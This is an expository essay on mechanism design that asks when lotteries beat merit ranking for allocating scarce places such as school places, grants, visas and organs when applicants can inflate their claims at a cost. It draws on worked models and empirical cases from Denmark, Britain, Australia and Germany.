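# Lotteries or merit: allocating scarce places when applicants can misreport at a cost

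## Scarce places and applicants who can inflate their claims

Public bodies allocate many things without selling them, such as school places, subsidised homes, research grants, work visas and organs for transplant. When more people apply than there are places, they need a rule for choosing among the applicants. They can rank applicants by merit or need and take them from the top, draw lots, or combine the two by giving stronger applicants better odds. Economists study such choices in mechanism design, the theory of how to set rules for people who know things that the rule-maker does not. The problem gets harder when applicants can make themselves look more deserving than they are by spending effort or money that benefits nobody else. A strict ranking then rewards that effort along with merit, and a lottery can be the better rule even though it seems to discard useful information.

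Applicants to Danish high schools list up to five schools, and a school that too many students put first has to turn some away. Until 2011 regional committees chose among them under vague instructions. From 2012 the committees had to go by travel time between home and school, and from 2017 by distance. A family could instantly change a student's official address online, for example to the home of a relative closer to the school. *Playing the system* (Bjerre-Nielsen, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) uses population registers to compare municipalities where schools were heavily oversubscribed with the rest of the country, before and after the 2012 reform. In the oversubscribed municipalities, the share of applicants who changed address in the five months before the deadline roughly doubled, from a base of 0.6 percent. Elsewhere it did not. In 2018 the municipality of Copenhagen began to ask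 parents for proof that a move was genuine, and the extra address changes there almost disappeared, which is strong evidence that few of these students had really moved. The students who changed address came mainly from better-off families, and others lost places as a result. In the paper's simulation, more than a quarter of those who missed their first-choice school would have had an offer there if nobody had manipulated an address.

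Distance was a reliable guide to who lived near a school while little depended on it. According to Goodhart's law, once rewards depend on a measure, people try to change the measure itself, and it becomes unreliable. In *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026) use "falsification" for anything people do to alter a score at a cost to themselves that also wastes society's resources. Their examples include firms that understate their workforce to escape legal obligations and doctors who manipulate their patients' priority on transplant waiting lists. In *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, Li and Qiu (2026) point to applicants for American public housing who hid income and assets, contractors who set up shell companies to feign capacity, and scientists who oversell their research plans. *Selective Verification in Centralized Admissions*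 (2026) describes how residence also counts towards priority in New York City's kindergartens and many English schools. English authorities can withdraw an offer that a family won with false information.

### The model

Li and Qiu model these cases with a planner, who designs the rule for allocating k identical places among n applicants, where n is larger than k. Each applicant has a merit θ, a number for how deserving they are by the planner's standard, such as need for housing or scientific promise for grants. Applicants know their own merit, but the planner and the other applicants know only how merit is distributed in the population.

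What the planner sees is a signal s from each applicant. An applicant who does nothing special sends a signal equal to true merit, for free. Sending a lower one is free too. Raising the signal above true merit costs η for every unit of inflation:

cost of signal s for an applicant of merit θ = η · max(s − θ, 0)

A place is worth 1 to everyone. An applicant who has a chance x of a place and sends signal s therefore has utility

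u = x − η · max(s − θ, 0)

When η is 0.5, inflating a claim by one unit takes effort equal to half the value of a place. No applicant would inflate by more than 1/η units, because the effort would then outweigh the value of the place.

Perez-Richet and Skreta include technical costs, the discomfort of lying and expected penalties in the cost of falsifying, and η can stand for all of them. Copenhagen's demand for proof raises η. Assuming that the cost rises in a straight line with the size of the lie is a simplification. A false address costs about the same whether it brings a student one kilometre closer to the school or ten, so Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues give deception a fixed cost in their model. Perez-Richet and Skreta allow the cost to rise faster or more slowly than the size of the lie.

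The analysis also assumes that no money changes hands and that the planner announces the rule in advance and keeps to it. Sometimes the place is itself money, as with a grant, and in other cases the law forbids payments or a price would select the wrong people. The second assumption restricts what the planner can do. Suppose a planner promises to treat two similar applicants almost alike, and both therefore report honestly. The planner can now see which of them is slightly better and will be tempted to break the promise. If applicants expect that, they will inflate their claims.

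### What the planner wants

The planner cares about giving places to the most deserving and about how the applicants fare. Li and Qiu combine the two aims with a weight α between 0 and 1. The planner maximises the expected value of

α · Σ θᵢxᵢ + (1 − α) · Σ uᵢ

where the sums run over all applicants. The first sum, matching efficiency, is the total merit of those who receive places. The second is the utilitarian objective, in which every applicant's utility counts equally, net of what that applicant spent on inflation.

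The utilitarian part, which Li and Qiu describe as a concern for fairness, is narrower than that in this model. Every place is worth 1 to whoever gets it, so when the planner fills all k places, the utilities add up to k minus the total cost of inflating claims, regardless of who gets the places. The planner is in effect trading the winners' merit against the effort that all applicants waste, including the losers. The meaning of the weight α also depends on the scale on which the planner measures merit, so an α of 0.7 need not express the same priorities in a housing programme as in a grant programme.

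### An example with two applicants

Applicants choose their signals without knowing how deserving their rivals are, so they care about their average chance of a place over all the rivals they might face. This average is the interim allocation, Q(θ). The interim utility, U(θ), is Q(θ) minus the cost of the signal.

Two applicants compete for one place. Each has merit 0 or 0.5 with equal probability, and η is 0.5. The planner wants to use the efficient rule, Q_E, which gives the place to the applicant with the higher merit and tosses a coin when the two are equal. An applicant of merit 0 faces another applicant of merit 0 half the time and wins half of those tosses, but never beats a stronger rival, so the probability of winning, Q(0), is 0.25. An applicant of merit 0.5 always beats a weaker rival and wins half of the tosses against an equal one, so Q(0.5) is 0.75.

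If everyone were honest, utility would equal the chance of a place. But an applicant of merit 0 can raise that chance by 0.5 by sending a signal of 0.5 at a cost of only 0.25, and so would misreport. To keep the ranking intact, the planner has to set the bar at a signal of 1, which would cost the weaker applicant 0.5 and cancel the gain. The stronger applicant must then also signal 1, at a cost of 0.25, and gets U(0.5) = 0.5 instead of 0.75. The weaker applicant reports honestly and gets U(0) = 0.25, so all the waste in this example falls on the stronger applicant, whom the planner wanted to reward.

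Collecting claims first and asking only the likely winner to back them up, in order to save some of this effort, can leave the stronger applicant worse off. Li and Qiu (2023), in *Mechanism Design under Costly Signaling*, show this with the same two merits and a cost that grows with the square of the inflation. Weaker applicants would then bear the cost of a false claim only when it won, so the planner has to ask the winner for a signal of about 1.15, where 1 had been enough. The stronger applicant's utility falls from 0.625 to 0.589. Li and Qiu prove a similar result for a broad class of costs, so the planner loses nothing by considering only rules that turn signals directly into chances of a place.

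### Three kinds of rule

Under a deterministic rule, the signals decide who gets a place, and chance only breaks exact ties. A pure lottery ignores the signals and gives everyone the same chance. A weighted lottery gives applicants with higher signals a better chance, but for at least some applicants the chance stays strictly between 0 and 1. All three rules can be used in the two-person example. In the weighted lottery below, an applicant with the higher signal wins with probability 3/4, and equal signals lead to a coin toss.

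| Rule | Q(0) | Q(0.5) | U(0) | U(0.5) | Matching efficiency | Summed utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic (efficient) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Weighted lottery | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 1 |
| Pure lottery | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |

Nobody inflates under the weighted lottery, because a false signal of 0.5 would still take the weaker applicant 0.25 in effort and would now raise the chance of a place by only 0.25. The weighted lottery loses 0.0625 of matching efficiency compared with the deterministic rule but saves 0.25 in wasted effort, so with these numbers the planner prefers it whenever α is below 0.8.

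The three rules all appear in the history of the H-1B visa, which lets employers in the United States hire foreign specialists for a limited time. Congress caps new visas at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. When employers asked for more, the immigration service chose among their requests at random. In January 2021 the government issued a rule that would have ranked registrations by wage level, and it expected none at the lowest of the four levels to be selected. A federal court vacated the rule later that year. The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), in force since February 2026, replaces the equal draw with a weighted one, in which workers at the highest wage level are entered four times, those at the next level three times, then twice, and those at the lowest level once.

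An employer inflates its claim if it picks a misleading occupation code or job location to reach a higher wage level. Actually paying a higher wage is not inflation, because the worker receives the money and the department wants employers to pay more. Even under the equal draw, several employers could register the same worker and so improve that worker's odds, until the department began to count each person once in 2024.

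### Three neighbouring problems

Costly misreporting falls between two cases that economists have studied for much longer. In the first, lying is free, so η is 0. Since everyone wants a place equally, everyone claims whatever gives the best chance, and the planner can do no better than a pure lottery. In the second, nobody can fake the evidence. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), in *Score-based mechanisms*, note that the standard models of evidence allow only zero and infinite costs, because a person who holds a document can show it for free and a person who lacks it cannot produce it. If every false claim had an infinite cost, the planner could identify each applicant's merit and pick the best without any waste. School addresses, income statements and grant proposals fall between these cases, since applicants can falsify them at some cost.

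In some models, the planner can pay to verify claims, and the difficulty lies in deciding whose to check. The literature review in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) distinguishes these from models in which misreporting itself costs the applicant something, even if nobody audits the claim. Copenhagen's policy had elements of both, since officials spent time on documents and families found it harder to lie.

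In Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, workers spend effort, classically on education, because employers cannot otherwise see who is able. Li and Qiu's model resembles this but differs in two ways. First, their applicants can show their true merit without effort and spend effort only to exaggerate it, so a more deserving applicant has a head start. Second, Spence's employers pay each worker according to the ability they infer, whereas applicants for school places or grants face one planner with a fixed number of places. One applicant's gain is therefore another's loss, so inflation by some can push others to inflate to keep up.

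### The argument for lotteries

The case for randomising in this setting has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Inflation is wasted effort. It costs the applicant η per unit and adds nothing to anyone's merit or to the number of places.
2. The applicants' welfare counts. The planner puts some weight on it, so α is below 1 and wasted effort is a loss from the planner's own point of view.
3. A steep rule gives applicants a reason to inflate. It pays to raise a signal whenever the improvement in the chance of a place is worth more than the cost. At a fixed cutoff the chance jumps from 0 to 1, so everyone whose merit lies less than 1/η below the cutoff gains by inflating up to it.
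4. Applicants near the margin differ little in merit. If the planner gives a place to someone just below the cutoff instead of someone just above it, the total merit of the winners hardly changes.
5. Flattening the rule near the margin therefore saves much and loses little. When chances rise gently across a narrow band of merit around the cutoff, applicants inside the band no longer gain by inflating, and those somewhat above it need less effort to stay ahead of them. A place that goes to the wrong person within the band costs the planner, in merit, no more than the width of the band.

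## What picking the highest scores costs the applicants

The argument for lotteries depends on strict selection wasting a lot of effort. The amount depends on how many applicants have the means to inflate their claims and how much they value a place. The calculation is easy to follow in a simple case with many applicants.

### A cutoff for half the applicants

Merit is spread evenly from 0 to 1, there are places for half the applicants, a place is worth 1, and η is 2. A planner who could see merit would take everyone above 0.5. Li and Qiu show that the efficient rule approaches a cutoff of this kind as the numbers of applicants and places grow in proportion.

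Suppose the planner promises a place to anyone with a signal of 0.5 or more. An applicant of merit 0.4 can reach that bar by inflating their signal by 0.1, at a cost of 0.2, and win a place worth 1. An applicant of merit 0.1 can do the same at a cost of 0.8 and still gain 0.2. Only an applicant of merit 0 would gain nothing, because the cost would equal the value of the place. Nearly everyone therefore reaches the bar, and the planner has twice as many qualifying applicants as places.

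To fill the places with the right people, the planner has to raise the bar until only half the applicants find it worth reaching. Nobody will inflate their score by more than 1/η, which is 0.5 units here, so everyone with merit above b − 0.5 clears a bar set at b. They make up a share of 1.5 − b of the pool. That share is 70 percent at a bar of 0.8, and it falls to half only when the bar reaches 1, the highest merit anyone has.

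With the bar at 1, everyone with merit above 0.5 wins a place, as the planner wanted, but they all have to inflate their scores to get one. An applicant of merit θ incurs a misreporting cost of 2(1 − θ).

| Merit | Signal sent | Cost of inflation | Place | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | yes | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | yes | 0.5 |
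| 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | yes | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | 1 |

The cost falls in a straight line across the winners, from 1 for the least deserving to 0 for the most deserving, and averages 0.5. Since half the pool wins, the waste is 0.25 per applicant, which is half of the 0.5 per applicant that the places are worth. The least deserving winner ends up no better off than someone who was turned away.

A pure lottery would leave the applicants with the full 0.5, twice as much as they keep when places go to the highest scores. But it would lower the average merit of those who get places from 0.75 to 0.5, a much larger drop than under a rule that randomises only near the margin.

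### Why larger prizes bring more waste

If a place is instead worth 2 and everything else stays the same, applicants are willing to inflate their scores by up to 1, so the bar has to rise to 1.5. The same people win, but each winner's cost of misreporting rises by 1. The waste per applicant rises from 0.25 to 0.75, which is three quarters of what the places are now worth.

The winners gain nothing from the larger prize. The bar always settles where the last applicant admitted, at merit 0.5, just breaks even. A stronger winner needs less inflation than that applicant and keeps only the effort saved, 2(θ − 0.5), which does not depend on the value of a place. Any increase in that value beyond 1 therefore goes entirely into effort. Economists call this rent dissipation, meaning that competitors use up the value of a prize in trying to win it.

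Making scores easier to inflate has the same effect. If η falls from 2 to 1 while a place is still worth 1, the bar again rises to 1.5 and the waste reaches three quarters of the value of the places. Each unit of exaggeration costs less, but applicants need to exaggerate so much more that their total cost rises.

In this example nobody spends on a signal and then loses, because the pool is so large that all the applicants know whether they can reach the bar. In smaller competitions they cannot know. Suppose two applicants know they have equal merit and compete for one place, worth 1 to each, that goes to the higher signal. If either chose a predictable signal, the other would send a slightly higher one. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only their own behaviour, each spends a random amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. Together they spend 1 on average,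 which is the full value of the place, and the loser gets nothing back. A coin toss would have given both the same chance without any spending.

Research funding has features of both cases. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, model scientists who compete for grants by writing proposals, where a strong proposal takes less work if the idea behind it is good. When reviewers judge perfectly, the outcome looks like the cutoff example: scientists whose ideas are above a threshold all write equally strong proposals, and the rest don't apply. As the number of grants shrinks, the effort per grant approaches the scientific value of the project, so in the extreme case of one grant for a great many applicants, the programme produces no net gain for science.

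The model also includes a form of larger prize, the promotion or prestige that a grant can bring on top of the research it pays for. These private rewards make scientists work harder on proposals without changing which ones win. When grants are few, the science lost to writing proposals can then exceed the science the grants support. Reviewers' errors reduce this loss, because scientists gain less from perfecting a proposal when the panel cannot tell the best ones apart. Gross and Bergstrom chose their numerical values for illustration and did not estimate them from data, so the model shows how a large loss could arise but not how large it is.

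### The time that goes into grant applications

*On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known measurement of the time applicants spend. It surveyed researchers who had applied in March 2012 to the main scheme of Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, the country's largest funder of medical research. Soon after the deadline, before anyone knew the results, the researchers reported how many days they had spent on each proposal. A new proposal took an average of 38 working days of researchers' time, and a resubmission took 28. For all 3,727 proposals, this comes to about 550 working years and 66 million Australian dollars in salaries, or 14 percent of the council's funding budget.

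The council funded 731 of the proposals. *A survey of early-career researchers in Australia* estimates that 435 of the 550 years went into unfunded proposals. This assumes that successful and unsuccessful proposals took equally long, which fits Herbert and colleagues' finding that an extra ten days of work did not raise the chance of success. The 285 researchers in the analysis reported their own time, and only 30 of the 51 research offices that the team approached had forwarded the invitation. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out time spent by administrators and reviewers, and time spent on proposals that researchers abandoned.

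The British figures are newer and cover reviewing as well. In *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026) studied applications to four schemes run by the Medical Research Council and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Between April 2022 and June 2023 they approached 12,617 applicants, reviewers and panel members, and 11 percent replied. The median applicant spent 15 days on an application, and the median lead applicant spent 25. The average application cost £24,445 in everyone's time, or 3 percent of the sum requested. But fewer than one in four succeeded, so the cost of all applications came to about 13 percent of the money awarded. Applicants bore 89 percent of that cost. People who resent the process may have been more likely to reply, which would push the estimates up.

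The 13 and 14 percent figures are not directly comparable with the 50 percent in the cutoff example, because the example compares effort with what a place is worth to the applicant, while the surveys compare it with the size of the grant, most of which goes on research costs. An £800,000 grant may be worth much less than that to the scientist who wins it, or a great deal if their career depends on it.

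Although more time did not bring more success, applicants may not be able to safely do less. In contest theory, effort and success can be unrelated across applicants even when each of them needs the effort. In the cutoff example, the winner with merit 0.9 spends a quarter of what the winner with merit 0.6 spends, yet either would lose the place by spending less. Two further surveys fit this reading. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists in the United States. Lead investigators spent an average of 116 hours on a proposal, and those hours had no bearing on whether it succeeded. In the British data, funded applicants had spent slightly longer than rejected ones, but they had spent less once Pollitt and colleagues adjusted for experience, role and other differences.

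If competition sets the amount of effort, shortening the form should save little time, because applicants will put the time saved into improving the rest of the proposal. Although the Australian council simplified its application process, the total time spent on applications rose from 574 working years in 2012 (a slightly higher estimate than the earlier one) to 614 in 2014, according to Medical Xpress' *Grant preparation blowout despite simplified NHMRC process* (2015). Gross and Bergstrom add that the time per proposal also rose, and that a switch to two-stage applications in two divisions of the American National Science Foundation did not noticeably cut the workload. These are before-and-after comparisons with no control group, so other changes could explain the results.

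*Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes a counterexample, a smaller Australian scheme for health services research whose applicants spent an average of only seven days applying. But contest theory predicts that applicants put in less effort when a grant is worth less to them, so comparing this scheme with a larger one cannot separate the effect of the short form from that of the smaller grant.

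### How much of the effort is waste

All these surveys measure time spent, and not all of that time is wasted. Applicants to the British schemes spent 14 percent of their preparation time on background reading and preliminary analysis, and another 14 percent on designing the research. They would have had to do much of this anyway if the project went ahead. Budgets, data management plans and similar documents took 18 percent. The largest share, 30 percent, went to the case for support, the proposal's main scientific argument, where it is hard to tell clearer thinking from salesmanship.

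Of the applicants who answered, 86 percent called the burden of preparing the application high or very high, but 80 percent said the work had refined their thinking to some extent. Pollitt and colleagues state that their study could not fully distinguish productive investment from avoidable burden. Doing so would require comparing the research people carry out after writing a full proposal with the research they would have done without writing one.

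Theorists have assumed, rather than measured, how much of the applicants' effort is useful. Gross and Bergstrom suppose in their examples that scientists recover a third of the cost of a proposal through sharper ideas. If that were right for Britain, the waste on the applicants' side would be about 8 percent of the money awarded. *Balancing Selection Efficiency and Societal Costs in Selective Contests* (Yan, 2024) treats all the effort in fierce competitions such as university admissions as a loss, arguing that well-prepared candidates learn little from preparing further. The case against rewarding effort is weaker where it raises real merit, as some studying must.

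The effort could still be worthwhile if it identified the best projects. Herbert and colleagues asked researchers with several proposals to rank them by how much they deserved funding, then looked at pairs in which the council had funded one proposal and rejected the other. The council had funded the researcher's favourite in 82 of 174 pairs, slightly fewer than expected by chance. Researchers may judge their own ideas badly. But the cutoff example assumes that the right people always win, and a real panel may not always choose them, even after applicants have put in the effort.

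### False claims

Registering a false address produces nothing of value, but an applicant can lose very little by doing it. In Denmark, a false address was punishable by a fine and could affect a family's taxes and benefits, but the authorities imposed no penalty when they only rejected a change. When Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues surveyed applicants in 2020 and 2021, 13 percent of respondents said they had considered changing their address to improve their chances, and 4 percent said they had done it. Only 15 to 20 percent of applicants replied. In the registers, which cover everyone, the doubling of address changes amounts to only about 0.6 percent of applicants. The practice was heavily concentrated, however, and at some schools more than one student in ten seems to have changed address only on paper.

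In the cutoff example, when applicants can easily inflate their scores, the bar rises and more effort is wasted, but the same applicants win. In Denmark, however, the bar could not keep rising because a student cannot live closer to a school than next door, so false addresses distorted the ranking. The harm fell mainly on the displaced students, whose classmates had average grades 0.2 standard deviations lower than those at their first-choice school. The total effort spent on false addresses was probably small.

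Housing programmes that admit everyone below a fixed income have the same problem as the bar at 0.5. The law sets the income limit, so officials cannot tighten it when too many people qualify, and false claims lengthen the queue instead. There is little evidence of how common these claims are. Li and Qiu rely on a 2005 report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of Congress, for their account of American applicants who hid income and assets, and give no figure for how many did so.

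Auditors have measured false reporting much more closely in German transplant medicine. Donor livers go first to the patients most likely to die within three months without one, as estimated by a score calculated from medical data that hospitals report. In 2012 it became public that a surgeon in Göttingen had sent in false data to get his patients livers sooner. Until then, auditors had looked only at individual suspicious cases, but afterwards they checked all 47 transplant centres, according to *Vertrauen schaffen durch Transparenz* (2015), an article in the German medical profession's journal, Deutsches Ärzteblatt.

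*Manipulationen in der Transplantationsmedizin* (Verrel, 2020) summarises the first round of audits. The auditors compared the data that hospitals had reported with the original patient records for 2,153 liver, heart and lung transplants, most of which took place before hospitals had any reason to expect an inspection. They judged that 14 of the 61 programmes had broken the rules systematically, and that nearly 19 percent of the cases were affected. Some hospitals had incorrectly reported dialysis, which raises a patient's score for a liver. Others had tested lung patients without their usual oxygen, which made them appear sicker. One heart centre gave a drug only at intervals and defended this as modern treatment, but the intervals exactly matched the deadlines for renewing a patient's urgent status.

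Verrel, a criminal lawyer, took part in many of the audits himself. The figure of 19 percent leaves out kidney and pancreas programmes, where auditors had found no such irregularities. Also, many of the breaches in liver programmes concerned a rule that patients must abstain from alcohol for six months. Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to treat the rule as binding in its absolute form, and some doctors who broke it were helping patients whom it should not have excluded.

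The main losers were patients overtaken on the list by others whose doctors had lied. Perez-Richet and Skreta suggest that everyone waiting may also have lost out, citing an estimate that organ donation in Germany fell by 20 to 40 percent after the scandal. It is doubtful that the scandal caused the fall. *Evaluation of underidentification of potential organ donors in German hospitals* notes that public consent to donation remained high and that the number of people with donor cards almost doubled over the decade. *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival* reports that the number of deceased donors had been falling since 2010, two years before the public heard about Göttingen.

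## What each of the planner's two aims would choose alone

The planner's weight on matching, α, determines how heavily wasted effort counts against strict selection. Setting α to 1 and then to 0 isolates each aim in turn.

### Merit alone

When α is 1, the planner maximises the total merit of those who get places and ignores what applicants spend. The best choice is then the efficient rule, which ranks applicants strictly. In Li and Qiu's model, applicants cannot defeat this ranking as long as inflating a signal costs something, because the planner can set the bar as high as necessary. In the cutoff example, doubling the value of a place triples the waste, but the same people win, so this planner considers the two outcomes equally good.

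In practice, the bar cannot always be raised, as the Danish schools showed. Even a planner who does not care about the applicants may have a reason to count their effort. For example, a research council that wants as much good science as possible loses some of it when scientists spend weeks on proposals.

### Welfare alone

When α is 0, the planner cares only about the sum of utilities. Each place is worth 1, so that sum reaches its maximum of k, the number of places, whenever the planner fills every place and no applicant inflates their report.

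Many rules, including a pure lottery, give applicants no reason to misreport. In the cutoff example, where merit runs evenly from 0 to 1 and η is 2, the planner could give each applicant a chance equal to their merit. These chances average one half, which matches the places available for half the applicants. Raising the signal by 0.1 would cost 0.2 and add only 0.1 to the chance of a place, so everyone reports honestly. The winners' average merit is two thirds, compared with one half under a pure lottery.

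A planner with α = 0 is indifferent between these rules. Even allocating places in alphabetical order would do as well, because it gives nobody a reason to inflate and the places are worth the same whoever gets them. But any weight on merit, however small, makes the planner prefer rules that use the signals. In Li and Qiu's model, a pure lottery is therefore never the best rule once α is above 0 and inflation has a cost. For α between 0 and 1, the optimal rule ranks applicants strictly over some ranges of merit and randomises over others.

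### When a place is worth more to some applicants

This indifference depends on the assumption that everyone values a place equally. If a subsidised flat is worth far more to one family than to another, a planner who cares only about welfare would like to know which family wants it more. Where money is ruled out, the planner can find out by asking for something burdensome and useless, such as hours in a queue, and seeing who is willing to do it. Economists call this money burning, because the burden works like a price that nobody receives. *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (Hartline and Roughgarden, 2008) was motivated by computer networks, which can delay a user's traffic or require pointless calculations from the sender's machine but often cannot charge a fee.

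Suppose two applicants want one place and the planner gives it to whoever will bear the higher cost. The applicant who values it more wins after bearing a cost equal to the other's value, since the other gives up at that point. If the values are 5 and 2, the winner is left with 3. A coin toss would leave the winner with 3.5 on average, because neither applicant bears a cost. The toss leaves the winner with more on average unless one applicant values the place at least three times as much as the other.

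The planner does not know the individual values, but may know how they are distributed. Let F(v) be the share of applicants whose value is at most v, and f(v) the density at v, meaning how thickly applicants are clustered there. A rule gives an applicant of value v a chance Q(v) of a place and imposes an expected cost C(v), which leaves the applicant with

U(v) = v · Q(v) − C(v)

An applicant of value v can always behave like someone with a slightly lower value w. Doing so brings the same chance and the same cost, but the place is worth v − w more, so the applicant gets U(w) + (v − w) · Q(w). The rule is incentive compatible only if U(v) is at least that much. The reverse holds for the applicant of value w, who must not gain by imitating v. Together these two conditions imply that Q never falls as v rises, and that U rises at exactly the rate Q(v). If the lowest value is 0, then

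U(v) = ∫₀ᵛ Q(t) dt

The chances of a place therefore determine what everyone gains, and the costs follow from them. To find the average gain per applicant, suppose the planner slightly raises the chance of those with value t. Everyone with a value above t benefits, since they could always have imitated t, and they make up a share 1 − F(t) of the pool. The average gain is therefore the integral of (1 − F(t)) · Q(t), which is the same as

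E[U] = E[ (1 − F(v)) / f(v) · Q(v) ]

The ratio (1 − F)/f measures how much applicants' total utility rises per place given to people of value v, after allowing for all the effort the rule induces. To maximize that total, the planner would give places to the people whose values have the highest ratio, subject only to the restriction that the chance of getting a place must not fall as value rises.

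Its reciprocal, f/(1 − F), is the hazard rate. If the required effort rises slowly and each applicant drops out when it reaches their value, the hazard rate is the rate at which the remaining applicants drop out. There are three cases.

- If the hazard rate rises with v, the ratio falls. The planner would like to favour the applicants who want the place least, but then everyone would pretend to be one of them. The best remaining option is to give everyone the same chance, which is a pure lottery.
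- If the hazard rate falls, the ratio rises, and places should go to whoever will bear the highest cost.
- If the hazard rate goes up and down, the planner pools applicants over certain intervals of value, treating everyone in an interval alike, and ranks them strictly elsewhere. Each interval has to extend somewhat beyond the stretch where the ratio falls, until the average ratio inside matches the ratio at its edges.

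A bar followed by a lottery illustrates the test. If places are very scarce and the planner draws lots among everyone willing to bear a cost p, each place yields the average amount by which those applicants' values exceed p. Raising p reduces this average when hardly anyone wants a place much more than the rest do, because the extra cost outweighs the gain from selecting keener applicants, but increases it when a small minority wants a place enormously.

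### Three populations

Two applicants and one place are enough to check the test. Under the contest, the place goes to the applicant who values it more, and the average wasted effort equals the average of the lower value. These averages are the same whether only the winner makes the effort or both applicants do, because the chance of winning at each value determines the expected effort. In the three populations below, values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, or follow F(v) = 1 − (1 + v)⁻², which also has mean 1 but includes a few very large values.

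| Values | Hazard rate | Left by a lottery | Winner's value in a contest | Effort burnt | Left by a contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 0 to 1 | rises | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Exponential | constant | 1 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Few very large | falls | 1 | 5/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 |

In the first population, nobody values the place at more than twice the average, and the contest wastes more than it gains by finding the keener applicant. In the third, one applicant in a hundred values the place at nine times the average or more, and finding such a person is worth the effort.

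Chakravarty and Kaplan (2010), in *Optimal Allocation without Transfer Payments*, obtain the same figures for the first population. For the third, they use values twice as large and get totals of 2 and 2⅔. They also let the planner give more weight to some applicants' welfare than to others'. With evenly spread values, a lottery is optimal under any weights because no applicant is better off with the contest. An applicant of value v expects v/2 from the coin toss and v²/2 from the contest.

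In the other two populations, most applicants would prefer a coin toss, even though the contest does at least as well in total. With exponential values, the totals are equal, but only the fifth of applicants with values above about 1.6 do better in the contest. In the third population, the contest leaves applicants a third more in total, but three quarters of them would be better off with the coin toss. A utilitarian planner would still choose the contest there, because the quarter with the highest values gain more than the rest lose.

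### Caps, minimum bids and unequal costs

Chakravarty and Kaplan give an example in which neither a lottery nor a contest is best. Rank applicants from 0 to 1 by how much they want the place, and let its value to each be half the square of their rank. With two applicants, a lottery and a contest each leave an expected value, net of effort, of 1/6, or about 0.167. The best rule leaves 0.184. It gives applicants above rank 1/4 equal chances against one another and ranks those below strictly. The planner can do this by capping the effort that counts, for example by ignoring time in a queue beyond a certain number of hours. An applicant at rank 1/4 is just willing to go to the cap, which takes five and a half times the highest effort anyone makes below it, because doing so raises the chance of winning from 1/4 to 5/8.

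When the value distribution has a thick upper end, the planner can instead pool the applicants with the lowest values. In another example, the lowest 91 percent of applicants share a lottery and only the top 9 percent compete. The planner achieves this by setting a minimum effort and drawing lots if nobody meets it. They compare this with entry to the New York marathon, where runners could secure a place by completing enough sanctioned races or posting a fast time, and the rest entered a draw.

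Chakravarty and Kaplan's model also allows the cost of effort to vary between people. An hour in a queue is a smaller burden for a pensioner than for a surgeon, but the planner sees only the hour. How much effort people will make depends on the value of the place to them divided by their cost of effort, while welfare depends on the two separately. They construct two populations in which this ratio is the same in both at every rank. The two populations would therefore behave identically in any queue, and a planner who observed only waiting times could not tell them apart. A contest is optimal for the first population and a lottery for the second, where the people most willing to queue value the place very little but hardly mind waiting.

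Contests also do badly when much of the place's value is the same for every applicant. If both applicants in the third population above valued the place at 1 more, the lottery would leave 2 instead of 1, but the contest would still leave 4/3, because the applicants' extra effort would use up the added value. Chakravarty and Kaplan prove that if everyone bears the same cost for the same effort and the highest value is finite, a pure lottery is optimal whenever the common part of the value is large enough. Larger prizes in the cutoff example cause waste in the same way.

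### What the planner needs to know

The test requires the distribution of values, which a planner may not know. Hartline and Roughgarden study a much simpler rule, which sets a single required level of effort and draws lots among the applicants willing to meet it. For any set of applicants' values, some required level leaves applicants at least half of what the best symmetric rule would. They also design a procedure that finds a suitable level without prior knowledge. It picks a random part of the pool, works out the best level for those applicants, and applies it to the others. Half the time it holds a contest instead, in case a single applicant accounts for most of the value.

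They also compare a planner who can charge real payments with one who can only burn money. With real payments, the place can go to the person who values it most, and the money is not lost. Without them, the best rule can fall short by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of applicants. Rules with no payments of any kind can do much worse. If only one applicant in a thousand wants the place, a lottery gives it to that person one time in a thousand. The case for a lottery therefore depends on applicants all wanting the place to a broadly similar degree, as most applicants for a school place or a visa probably do.

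Laboratory evidence suggests that the lost time can be the larger problem. In *A study on allocation rules in booking systems* (Huang, Liu and Zhang, 2023), participants divided their time between trying to book a good and doing productive work. The work they gave up to queue caused a larger loss than all the other sources of inefficiency, and a lottery removed almost all of that loss. Queues are usually defended on the grounds that waiting reveals who values the good most, and the experiment does not establish that lotteries are better in general, because the result depends on how the experimenters set participants' values for the good and the pay for work.

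The hazard rate also matters for what officials tell people about a queue. Hirsch and Tang (2025) study what happens when applicants learn that a queue is longer than they had believed. Many rush to join at once, which makes who gets served partly random. Compared with giving no information, this randomness raises total welfare if the hazard rate of values is increasing and lowers it if the hazard rate is decreasing.

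### Scarcity

In the money-burning model, the best rule does not switch between lotteries and contests as places become scarcer. Condorelli (2012), in *What money can't buy*, finds that the optimal ranking of applicants is the same however scarce the goods are and however much they differ in quality. The ratio (1 − F)/f depends only on the distribution of values, so a planner with more places goes further down the same list.

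Condorelli also considers applicants who differ in ways the planner can see. If hazard rates rise, the planner should rank applicants by their expected value, given what is known about them, and ask for no effort. This produces a priority list, with a lottery among applicants who look the same. If hazard rates fall and the applicants look alike, the goods go to those who exert the most effort.

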